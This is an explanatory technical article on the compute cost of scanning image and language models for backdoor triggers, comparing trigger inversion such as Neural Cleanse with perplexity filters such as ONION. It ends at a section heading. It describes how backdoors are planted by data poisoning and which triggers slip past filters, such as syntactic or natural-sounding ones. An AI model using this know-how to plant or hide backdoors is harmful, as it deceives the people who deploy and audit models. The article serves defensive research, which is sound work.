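# The compute cost of searching for backdoor triggers, from image classifiers to language models

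## Backdoors, trigger search and what each step costs

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The output that the trigger produces is called the target, which can be a class label, a single token (a word or a piece of one), a fixed text or a kind of behaviour. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

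*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, illustrates the idea with an image classifier. The trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner and the target is label 4. The attacker stamps the square on some of the training images, changes their labels to 4 and trains the model on the altered set. The trained model then labels any image with the square as 4 and labels other images correctly. The paper reports that BadNets, an earlier attack of this kind, had an attack success rate (the share of inputs that a trigger sends to the target) of over 99% on handwritten digits, without hurting the model's normal performance.

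In text, a single ordinary word can be a trigger, like the white square in images. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a text classifier that outputs the attacker's label when a sentence contains the word "immensity". The scanning techniques they set out to improve on failed to flag this model.

Backdoors also differ in which inputs they affect. A universal backdoor makes the model assign the target label to inputs of every class. A label-specific backdoor works only on inputs of one source class, so the white square might make the model classify images with label 7 as label 4 but have no effect on other images. Label-specific backdoors are harder to search for because the source class is unknown as well as the target.

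### Inspecting the model or filtering its inputs

A defender can examine the model before using it, or examine each input while the model is in use. TrojAI, a backdoor-detection research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, concentrated on examining finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), says this was because many organisations take their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

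To examine a model by trigger inversion, the defender picks a suspected target and starts from an arbitrary pattern. He adds the pattern to a handful of clean samples (ordinary inputs without a trigger), runs them through the model and measures how far the outputs are from the target. He then adjusts the pattern to bring them closer, and repeats. If a small pattern eventually forces nearly all the samples to the target, the model may well have a backdoor with that target. The method requires the model's weights and a little clean data, but no inputs that contain the real trigger. Liu and colleagues assume up to 20 clean sentences per class, and Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, assume fewer than 20 clean images per class. The defender gets a judgment on whether the model has a backdoor and, with luck, an approximate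 trigger and its target.

Perplexity filtering works on the incoming text alone. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it) )

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. If the language model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Replace one of the ten with a word of probability 1/20,000 and it doubles, to about 40. A trigger word dropped into a sentence where it does not belong tends to have this effect, and ONION, a filter that Liu and colleagues describe, removes words one at a time to see whether the perplexity falls. The language model that does the scoring can be any competent one, and the filter never touches the suspect model.

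The filter checks whether a single input is suspicious. Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this sort cannot establish whether a model has a backdoor unless inputs with the trigger are available. If a defender filters inputs for a year and catches nothing, the model may be clean, the attacker may not have used the trigger yet, or the trigger may read like normal prose. A scan checks the model itself, but it offers no protection against a backdoor it misses.

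### Forward and backward passes

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, but computationally intensive. In their executive summary, they call traditional detection methods "computationally infeasible" for large language models, but give no figure there. An estimate can start from the compute needed for a single token.

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. A forward pass computes a model's output from its input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, nearly all of this work is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate, along with a correction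 that grows with the length of the text. Its parameter count excludes the embedding table, from which the model only looks up a vector for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks, P counts only the parameters active for that token.

A backward pass starts from the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one, and computes gradients: how much the loss would change if some quantity in the model changed slightly. It applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the cost for one layer. Write the layer as C = AB, where A holds the layer's inputs and B its weights, and call the loss ℓ. Then

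gradient for the weights: ∂ℓ/∂B = Aᵀ (∂ℓ/∂C)

gradient for the inputs: ∂ℓ/∂A = (∂ℓ/∂C) Bᵀ

The weight gradient and the input gradient are each a matrix product of the same size as the forward product, so each adds about 2P operations per token. Training uses the weight gradient to update the layer and the input gradient to carry the calculation back to the layer before. With the forward pass, the total is about 6P operations per token. Recent work such as *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still uses this count, with 2 operations per parameter and token forward and 4 backward.

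Trigger inversion changes the input pattern and leaves the weights alone, so the defender can skip the weight gradient. The defender must still compute the input gradient in every layer, because the trigger is at the start of the model and the loss is at the end. This takes 2P operations per token for the forward pass and 2P for the backward pass, or 4P in total.

The same count applies outside backdoor research, whenever people train something small against a fixed model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's compute per pass at slightly more than two thirds of full training's, with the small matrices accounting for the excess. Soft prompting is closer to trigger inversion, since it trains only a few vectors placed at the input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask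 It* (2026) applies soft prompting to a vision-language model of about 8 billion parameters and trains between 4,096 and 12,288 numbers, but the gradient still flows back through every frozen block. Likewise, each step of the search for a trigger of a few words takes two thirds of the compute of a full training step on the same text.

The 4P figure assumes that there is enough memory to keep the forward pass's intermediate results, which the backward pass reuses. When memory is short, software discards them and computes them again. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, therefore count three products with each frozen weight matrix: forward, recomputation and input gradient. Full recomputation brings trigger inversion back up to 6P. A published estimate that uses 6P is not necessarily wrong, but its author should explain the extra 2P.

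Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information across tokens, adds noticeable compute for long texts. How To Scale Your Model gives attention compute during training as T/(8D) of the weight-matrix work, for a text of T tokens and a model of width D. Trigger inversion freezes the weights, which reduces the weight-matrix work but not the attention work, because attention products involve no weights. By the same counting, the ratio rises by half, to 3T/(16D). With a width of 4,096, this is about 0.2% for a sentence of 50 tokens and 18% for a document of 4,000, so attention is negligible for the short sentences typical of a scan.

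Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* allows operations to be estimated from the parameter count only when a model does not share parameters. A convolutional image classifier applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so a forward pass takes far more operations than twice the parameter count. The defender therefore has to find F, the number of operations in one forward pass, from the architecture or a profiler. Computing the input gradient takes about F more operations, so each image takes roughly 2F operations per step.

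### The cost of a whole scan

A scan consists of many separate searches. Shen and colleagues call each one an arm, a term from the mathematics of slot machines: an arm is a suspected target alone, or a pair of source class and target. The cost of the scan is then

operations = arms × optimization steps × clean samples × tokens per sample × 4P

"Clean samples" means the samples that go through the model in one step, so the number is 20 for a defender who holds 200 sentences but uses 20 per step. "Tokens per sample" includes the trigger. For convolutional image models, 2F replaces the last two factors.

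In Shen and colleagues' count, a search for universal backdoors over N classes has N arms, one per target class. A search for label-specific backdoors has N × (N − 1) arms, one for each ordered pair of different classes. With ten classes, that is 10 arms for universal backdoors and 90 for label-specific ones.

In a small invented example, a text classifier with 100 million parameters sorts sentences into four topics. The defender has 20 clean sentences per topic, each 30 tokens long once the trigger is added, and allows 200 steps per arm.

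- One token costs 4 × 100 million = 4 × 10⁸ operations, and one sentence 30 times that, 1.2 × 10¹⁰.
- A universal arm uses the sentences of the three other topics, 60 in all. One step costs 7.2 × 10¹¹ operations, and 200 steps cost 1.44 × 10¹⁴.
- Four universal arms cost 5.76 × 10¹⁴.
- A label-specific arm uses only the 20 sentences of its source topic. One step costs 2.4 × 10¹¹, and 200 steps cost 4.8 × 10¹³.
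- Twelve label-specific arms cost 5.76 × 10¹⁴.

The two totals are equal because a universal arm that uses every available sample processes N − 1 times as many samples as a label-specific arm, and there are 1/(N − 1) as many universal arms. Shen and colleagues, like others, describe label-specific scanning as quadratic in the number of classes and universal scanning as linear. This is true of the number of arms, but it is true of operations only if both kinds of arm process the same number of samples per step. If the defender draws just 20 sentences in total from the other three topics for each universal step, the universal scan drops to 1.92 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the label-specific scan takes three times as many. With a thousand classes, it would take 999 times as many. So the first thing to check in a published comparison is how many samples each arm used.

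A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would complete 5.76 × 10¹⁴ in about six seconds. Real scans take longer, often much longer, because small batches of short sentences leave much of a processor idle. Operation counts are useful for comparing methods and for extrapolating from one model to another, but they are poor predictors of running time.

Perplexity filtering uses no gradients. Scoring a text once takes 2 operations per token for each parameter of the scoring model, regardless of the suspect model's size or number of targets.

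### Three quantities behind "vocabulary size"

Claims that a scan becomes expensive because of the vocabulary can refer to quite different things.

The input vocabulary is the set of words or tokens from which a text trigger can be built. For BERT, a transformer that many text classifiers use as their base, Liu and colleagues give a dictionary of around 30,000 words. The size of the dictionary has almost no effect on the compute needed for each step. To get gradients for a choice of word, some methods replace the table lookup by multiplying a vector with one entry per dictionary word by the embedding table. With 30,000 words and embeddings of 768 numbers, the product and its gradient take about 92 million operations per trigger position. They are computed once per step because every sample gets the same trigger, and in the example above they would add less than 0.05% to the compute for a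 label-specific step. The vocabulary instead affects the number of optimization steps. There are 900 million possible pairs of words, and although a gradient search does not try them one by one, it may need more steps or fresh starts to find a real word that works.

The number of possible targets determines the number of arms. For a classifier, the possible targets are the labels, regardless of the size of the input vocabulary. A sentiment classifier with two labels and 30,000 input words has two universal arms, so using 30,000 overstates the compute by a factor of 15,000. For a language model whose target is a single token, every token in the output vocabulary (the tokens that the model can emit) is a possible target. The input and output vocabularies of such a model are usually the same, which is presumably why people mistake the number of input words for the number of targets.

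A longer target text increases the compute per step because it adds tokens to each sample. A class label adds none, but the defender appends a fixed target text to each sample to measure how probable the model makes it. A 30-token sample with a 10-token target becomes 40 tokens long, so every step takes a third more compute. The increase is this modest only if the defender already suspects a particular text. Otherwise, length also multiplies the number of candidates. With an output vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million possible two-token targets, and testing each one separately would take 900 million searches.

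## What perplexity filtering costs per input

Two papers suggest that perplexity filtering needs little computation when the filter reads each text once. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) considers it for a router, a program that sends easy queries to a weak language model and hard ones to an expensive model. A defence is only worth using there if it costs far less to run than the expensive model, and the paper judges that scoring each query with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, meets this requirement. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that the filter might need no extra computation, because the served model already computes perplexity as it runs. ONION, a filter that removes words one at a time, needs far more computation because it rereads the text for each word.

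### Scoring a text in one pass

In single-pass scoring, the defender runs the text through the scoring model once and rejects the text if its perplexity is above a threshold chosen using trusted texts. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a scoring model with S parameters needs 2Sn operations for a text of n tokens.

Suppose the scorer is the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the served model has 8 billion. From these sizes, we can calculate that the scorer needs 2.48 × 10⁸ operations per token and the served model 1.6 × 10¹⁰. The scorer's parameter count includes the embedding table because GPT-2 also uses it to turn its final vectors into token probabilities. The filter therefore adds about 1.6% to the computation needed to process the prompt, whether the prompt has 50 tokens or 500. If the served model also writes a 200-token reply to a 50-token prompt, the filter's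 share of all operations falls to 0.3%.

The same filter adds relatively more compute when the model it protects is small. The base version of BERT is about as large as the small GPT-2, and *RAP* (2021), which proposes a rival filter, treats one perplexity calculation as roughly equal to one BERT prediction. A single perplexity calculation per input therefore roughly doubles the compute for each classification.

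Taking the perplexity from the served model itself also adds some compute. To start its reply, the model needs a prediction only after the last token of the prompt, so serving software commonly skips the output layer at earlier positions, but perplexity requires that layer at every position. In an 8-billion-parameter model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and an output vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the layer has 524 million weights. Using it at every position adds about 6.6% to the compute for prompt processing, four times as much as running GPT-2 separately. This method also relies on the suspect model for scoring. If the attacker trained that model on texts containing the trigger, it may give the trigger a higher probability than a clean model would.

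A single score for the whole text becomes less sensitive to one unlikely word as the text gets longer. In the earlier example, one word of probability 1/20,000 among ten tokens doubled the perplexity. Among 500 tokens, the same word raises it by only 1.4%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a windowed version that averages over short stretches of the text. It reuses the token probabilities the scorer has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

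### ONION: removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for the trigger word itself. The procedure is a form of leave-one-out scoring:

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity p₀ of the full text.
2. For each word i, the filter removes that word alone, and GPT-2 computes the perplexity pᵢ of the rest.
3. The difference fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ is the word's suspicion score.
4. The filter deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the suspect model.

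The defender sets the threshold on clean samples, as low as possible without hurting the model's accuracy. If there are no clean samples, Qi and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.

The trigger "mn" scores 148.78 in the sentence "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition". Ordinary words can score highly too. The word "soccer" scores 86.90 in a review that mentions a film's "soccer action", while the trigger "mb" scores 86.88 in another sentence, so any threshold that removes "mb" also removes "soccer".

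Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets against five attacks. On average, it reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean texts by about one point. They also tried two more elaborate searches for the best combination of words to delete. Each kept 60 candidate sentences and ran for up to 20 rounds, so a 20-word sentence could require about 1,200 perplexity calculations, compared with 21 for ONION. Neither search improved the results overall. They call ONION efficient but give no running times for it.

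### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

Suppose the filter removes one token at a time from a text of n tokens. The scorer reads the full text once and then n shortened texts of n − 1 tokens each:

tokens scored = n + n(n − 1) = n²

For a text of W words and n tokens, GPT-2 processes about W × n tokens in total. This is somewhat less than n² because ONION removes whole words, and GPT-2 splits some words into several tokens.

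The table applies the count to the same pair of models. All its figures are calculated, and the percentages are relative to the compute the served model uses to process the prompt.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Single pass: tokens scored | Single pass: added cost | Leave-one-out: tokens scored | Leave-one-out: added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.6% | 2,500 | 78% |
| 500 | 500 | 1.6% | 250,000 | 775% |
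| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.6% | 4,000,000 | 3,100% |

For a prompt of about 65 tokens, leave-one-out scoring takes as much compute as the served model uses to process the prompt, and at 500 tokens it takes nearly eight times as much. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which also runs ONION with the small GPT-2, lists that model at 117 million parameters. Using that figure would lower all the percentages by about 6%.

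Because the number of scored tokens grows with the square of prompt length, a budget based on average length is too low. One prompt of 50 tokens and one of 500 average 275, which gives an estimate of about 151,000 scored tokens for the pair, but the actual total is 252,500.

Reusing earlier results can save about half of this work. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so removing a word doesn't change the results for earlier tokens. A scorer that stores these results and recomputes only what follows the removed word processes n + n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The added computation is then about 40% of the prompt processing at 50 tokens and nearly four times the prompt processing at 500, and it still grows with the square of the length.

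Batching reduces the delay but not the number of operations. The shortened texts are independent, so the scorer can process them all at once. For a short prompt, this may take little longer than a single pass, because one short text leaves most of a processor idle. Filtering a 500-token prompt, however, takes 6.2 × 10¹³ operations, or about 0.6 seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. The served model would process the same prompt in 0.08 seconds at that rate. Spreading the batch over eight processors would also cut the filter's delay to 0.08 seconds, but none of the eight could handle other requests during that time.

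### Measured running times

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports ONION's running time on four datasets. ONION took 0.99 seconds per text where texts averaged 19 words, 1.26 seconds at 25 words and 1.86 seconds at 32, or about 50 milliseconds per GPT-2 pass. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the arithmetic for a 19-word text would take about one millisecond in total, so nearly all the measured time is probably overhead from running many small passes.

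Film reviews averaging 228 words took 1.98 seconds, only twice as long as the 19-word sentences, although the n² count predicts about 140 times the work. Batching or truncating the reviews could explain this. Li and colleagues' proposed defence took between 0.26 and 0.47 seconds on the same datasets. It uses one forward and one backward pass through the suspect classifier, plus a pass through a separate screening model, regardless of text length.

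*BFClass* (2021) reports different speeds for ONION than Li and colleagues do, using the same two sources of text and a single Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card. ONION processed 2.1 short sentences per second, or about half a second each, but only 0.05 film reviews per second, or about 20 seconds each. The time per review is ten times Li and colleagues' figure, while the time per sentence is half of theirs. A faster or slower card cannot explain differences in opposite directions, so a defender should time ONION on their own texts and software before planning to use it.

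*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter added 42 milliseconds to a base inference time of 310 milliseconds, or 13.5%, on LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, with a context of 2,048 tokens. The filter was the slowest security component tested, followed by content moderation at 28 milliseconds. By operation count, a 124-million-parameter scorer would add only about 1%. The measured 13.5% would fit a scorer of about 1.8 billion parameters, or a much smaller one that uses the hardware poorly. Even for a single pass, the operation count can understate the added time by a factor of ten or more.

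### What the low price leaves out

None of these counts depends on the number of possible targets, so a filter uses the same amount of compute whether it protects a classifier with two labels or a language model that can emit 128,000 different tokens. But the filter runs on every input, so whether it uses less compute than a one-time scan depends on how many inputs the defender expects.

Filtering also does not determine whether a model has a backdoor, because a filter can detect nothing until an input with a trigger arrives. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) excludes filters of this kind from its comparison of scanners for that reason. A defender who must decide whether to accept a model from a vendor cannot replace a scan with a filter, however little compute the filter uses.

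Filters also miss triggers that read naturally. *RAP* tested ONION with thresholds that wrongly flagged about 1% of clean texts. When the trigger was a rare word in a product or film review, 3% to 8% of the triggered texts got past the filter, compared with over 99% when it was an ordinary sentence. Rare words were harder to catch in a toxic-language task, where 27% to 56% got through, because offensive texts already contain unusual words.

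Some triggers involve no insertion. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that uses sentence structure as the trigger, rewriting a sentence to begin with a clause such as "when you see a child suffer". Another attack swaps words for near-synonyms, such as "practically" for "almost". No single word is out of place, so ONION has nothing to delete. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) finds ONION effective against inserted triggers but not syntactic ones, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

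In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on backdoored language models. They measured how well it separated triggered from clean inputs by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ONION scored 0.794 on rare-token triggers, 0.653 on triggers in the instructions and 0.502 on triggers that depend on context, such as a date. It scored 0.226 on syntactic triggers, so it usually rated the triggered text as less suspicious than the clean text.

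Long texts are a problem for ONION even when the trigger is a conspicuous word. On film reviews, Li and colleagues found that it reduced the attack success rate by only 0.14 percentage points on average, because removing one word from a long document barely changes the perplexity. *RAP* reports much better results for ONION on reviews from the same source, with only 7% to 8% of rare-word triggers getting through. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues inserted five trigger words into each review and *RAP* only one, since a filter that removes four of five triggers may still leave the backdoor active.

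Perplexity filtering can also harm clean inputs. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that a filter may reject code, web addresses and mathematics because they naturally have high perplexity. ONION deletes words instead of rejecting the text, but this can change the classification. *BFClass* reports that ONION reduced accuracy from 84.7% to 80.2% on clean film reviews and from 91.4% to 85.2% on clean short sentences, a much larger loss than the one point that Qi and colleagues found.

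A trigger can also be in a system prompt or a retrieved document, where a filter that reads only the user's message misses it, so the filter has to score the whole context. For a 50-token message with 2,000 tokens of retrieved text, a single pass still adds 1.6% to prompt processing, but leave-one-out scoring processes 4.2 million tokens instead of 2,500. Wen and colleagues avoid scoring the input by monitoring the output. Their detector works in services that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the served model accepts or rejects them. An active backdoor usually makes the served model reject more proposals. The service already computes these decisions, so counting them requires no further model passes, but a service without a draft model would have to add one.

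## One search per class: Neural Cleanse on image models

Trigger inversion, unlike a perplexity filter, needs more compute as the number of targets grows. Neural Cleanse is the clearest example because its standard version runs a full search for every label. Wang and colleagues designed it for image classifiers, and later papers often compare their methods' running times with its.

For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images. It then checks whether one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, which would suggest a backdoor. To make a clean model label every image as a 7, a defender normally has to change a large part of each image. If the model has a backdoor with target 7, changing a few pixels is enough.

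### Finding the smallest trigger for one label

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image. A clean image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 1, only the pattern is visible, and where it is 0, the image is unchanged. Real triggers usually cover a pixel completely or not at all, but the mask can take values in between so that the search can adjust it using gradients. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the search adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

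For a suspected target y, the search minimizes

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images, where f is the model. The first term is the classification loss. The second is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers, multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. If it is too low, the trigger can spread over most of the image.

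Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search to keep the attack success rate above 99%. The program that does this, published by Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, works as follows:

1. λ starts at 0, so the search first looks for any pattern that works, whatever its size.
2. After ten consecutive steps with at least 99% success, the program sets λ to a starting value chosen by the user.
3. From then on, ten consecutive steps at 99% or more multiply λ by 1.5, and ten below 99% divide it by about 1.84.
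4. The program saves the smallest mask that reached 99%. It stops when λ has moved in both directions and 20 consecutive steps have failed to shrink that mask by more than 1%, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

A "step" in this program can include several batches of 32 images, each with its own forward pass, backward pass and trigger update. If the cost formula uses this step count, the number of clean samples per step is 32 times the number of batches in a step. The number of steps varies between labels because of the stopping rule, so a budget needs an average over several searches.

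The program keeps adjusting λ until the trigger works, so a high success rate is not evidence of a backdoor, and only the trigger's size can distinguish the target class from the others. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The recovered triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time in both clean and backdoored models, and the success rate for the backdoor's target class differed from those for other classes by less than one percentage point.

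### The outlier test

After N searches, the defender has N mask sizes s₁ to s_N. Neural Cleanse compares them using the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

MAD = median of |sᵢ − median(s)|

anomaly index of label i = |sᵢ − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

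Suppose ten searches give masks of 12, 55, 60, 64, 68, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 91 pixels. The median is 69 and the MAD is 10. The label with the 12-pixel mask has an index of 57/14.8, or about 3.8, and the test flags it. The next smallest mask, at 55 pixels, has an index of 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean version of each. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. But in the backdoored YouTube Face model, which recognizes 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 labels that no backdoor targeted.

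### Why one suspicious label is not enough

A defender who already suspects a particular label still has to search the others, because the outlier test has no fixed standard for a small trigger. It uses the other labels' results to establish what size is normal for that model. For PubFig, another face-recognition task, Neural Cleanse recovered a mask of about 171 pixels for the backdoor's target. That is 0.3% of a PubFig image but would be 22% of an image of a handwritten digit.

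In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove that the test can never flag a model with two labels. The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, even if one mask covers ten pixels and the other a thousand.

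Three labels are hardly better. Say the backdoor's target label needs 50 pixels. If the other two labels need 60 and 64, the index is 1.7 and the model passes. If they need 60 and 62, the index is 3.4 and the model fails. The result depends on the gap between the two clean labels, which is a poor estimate of normal variation.

Most of the comparison labels must also be free of backdoors. When Wang and colleagues put backdoors with different targets into one traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for handwritten digits and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, but too many masks were small for any of them to stand out.

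A fixed size limit would avoid the comparison. Shen and colleagues use one in their K-Arm method, but they chose its value using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender with only one unfamiliar model can't set the limit this way.

### From 5.2 hours to 17 days

On YouTube Face, Wang and colleagues report an average of 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. For their most complicated models, they say that a full scan can take up to 17 days. These models recognize 2,622 people, so the implied time per label is

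17 × 86,400 seconds / 2,622 ≈ 560 seconds

The 17-day figure may be a projection, because the reported detection results for these models come from a faster version that stops most searches early.

The longer scan covers only twice as many labels but takes about 78 times as long, because each search takes 38 times as long. YouTube Face images measure 55 by 47 pixels and pass through an eight-layer network. The larger models have 16 layers and take images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 19 times as many pixels. A larger model therefore makes each search slower even if the number of labels stays the same.

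The scan times differ far less than the networks' operation counts. Using the layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list, and assuming that the convolutions move one pixel at a time, a forward pass takes about 16 million operations in the small network and 31 billion in the large one, or about 1,900 times as many. Multiplying 14.6 seconds by 1,900 gives nearly eight hours per label, whereas the 17-day figure works out to about nine minutes per label. The small network probably leaves most of the graphics card idle, and the two scans may also have used different numbers of steps or images.

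It is therefore safer to time a few labels on the actual model and multiply the average time per label by N. The searches are independent, so the defender can divide them among several cards. Eight cards could cut 5.2 hours to about 40 minutes, although the total card time would stay the same.

### Linear and quadratic growth

If the time per search stays the same, a scan for universal backdoors takes twice as long for twice as many labels.

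These searches can miss a label-specific backdoor, because each one looks for a pattern that works on images from all the other classes. Wang and colleagues therefore propose searching all N × (N − 1) pairs of source and target classes and applying the outlier test to the pairs' mask sizes. They tried this on a handwritten-digit model with one such backdoor and found it.

YouTube Face has 1,283 × 1,282 = 1,644,806 pairs. At 14.6 seconds each, the scan would take about 24 million seconds, or 278 days on the same card. For the models with 2,622 labels, the scan would take about 122 years at 560 seconds per pair.

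Both figures assume that a search for a pair takes as long as a search for a label. This is plausible because Neural Cleanse processes images in batches of 32, whether they come from one class or a thousand. The total for pairs could be lower if searches on a single class finish in fewer steps, but they would have to finish more than a thousand times faster to match the universal scan of YouTube Face.

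More pairs also mean more false alarms. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 labels in YouTube Face, or 1.8% of those that no backdoor targeted. If the same rate applied to pairs, the defender would have to sort through about 30,000 false alarms.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra compute from a factor of N to log N. With a base-2 logarithm, that would cut 278 days to a little over two, but they leave evaluating the idea to future work.

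### Measured times on ImageNet models

Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, using a single Quadro RTX 6000 card. The scan for universal backdoors took about 221,000 seconds (61 hours) per model, though elsewhere in the paper they report "more than 55 hours". On seven backdoored and seven clean models, Neural Cleanse was right 71% of the time.

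The scan for label-specific backdoors did not finish. The paper mentions two weeks for one model, but scanning all 999,000 label pairs at the universal scan's speed of 221 seconds each would take seven years. Two weeks would cover about 5,500 pairs, or roughly 0.5% of the total. This comparison is rough because the label-specific tests included several other network architectures.

Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not scan a TrojAI model with only 23 classes within 15 hours. In the programme's first round, where models had five classes, a scan averaged 624 seconds. If those scans searched only for universal backdoors, each class took about 125 seconds. At that rate, the larger model's 23 universal searches and 506 pair searches would take about 18 hours.

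*SecurityNet* (2023) measured a scan time of 802 seconds for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a server with Nvidia A100 cards. It projects that ImageNet would take at least 100 times as long and calls that infeasible. A hundred times 802 seconds is about 22 hours, and Shen and colleagues' scan took 61 hours on one card. Even 61 hours may be acceptable for a model that an organisation plans to use for years, so "infeasible" better describes the label-specific scan.

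*Model X-ray* (2024) reports another scan of ten classes, which took 1,471 seconds on a small subset of ImageNet. The table compares these scans for universal backdoors. The times per label are calculated from the totals, except for the 14.6 seconds.

| Source | Model or dataset | Labels | Full scan | Time per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | TrojAI, first round | 5 | 624 s | 125 s |
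| *SecurityNet* | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 802 s | 80 s |
| *Model X-ray* | ImageNet subset | 10 | 1,471 s | 147 s |
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1,000 | 221,000 s (61 hours) | 221 s |
| Wang and colleagues | YouTube Face | 1,283 | 18,700 s (5.2 hours) | 14.6 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Larger face models | 2,622 | up to 17 days | up to 560 s |

The time per label varies by a factor of nearly 40, which the number of labels does not explain. CIFAR-10 took longer per label than YouTube Face despite newer hardware, presumably because the model was larger or the search used more steps. It is therefore hard to apply a published total to another model without knowing the original hardware, architecture, step count and images per step.

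Some published times do not cover a whole scan. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) lists 74.84 seconds for Neural Cleanse on traffic signs, but it describes its figures as processing times per sample, so the number is not comparable with the totals in the table.

### What a full search does not guarantee

An exhaustive search can cause false alarms. Shen and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse keeps optimizing for clean labels until it finds small natural features that work like triggers. A dog's nose pasted onto pictures of cats, for example, might make a model classify them as dogs. *SecurityNet* ran Neural Cleanse on public models that were very unlikely to contain backdoors, and the method flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on photographs of house numbers. One of the supposed triggers traced the outline of a bird and another the digit 8.

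Each search takes more compute on a deeper network, and the result can be less reliable. Qiu and colleagues tested clean and backdoored versions of four large architectures on two datasets, using a simple trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in the other five.

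Each search takes even longer when it covers more kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed pattern of pixels, so it can miss a backdoor that responds to some other change in the image. *UNICORN* (2023) covers a wider range of triggers and takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model. *BAN* (2024) reports that FeatureRE, another trigger-inversion method, needs more than two hours for one class of a 200-class ImageNet subset, or over 400 hours for all 200. At the same time per class, a universal scan of 1,000 classes would take at least 83 days.

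## Searching fewer classes: early stopping, K-Arm and pre-screening

A full Neural Cleanse scan spends most of its time on labels that turn out to be clean. Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough trigger within its first few steps and that the remaining steps mostly trim it. A defender can therefore stop every search early, compare the rough triggers and finish only the promising ones. This saves a lot of time, but the scan misses the backdoor if the trigger for the real target label is still large at the cut-off.

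### Stopping most searches early

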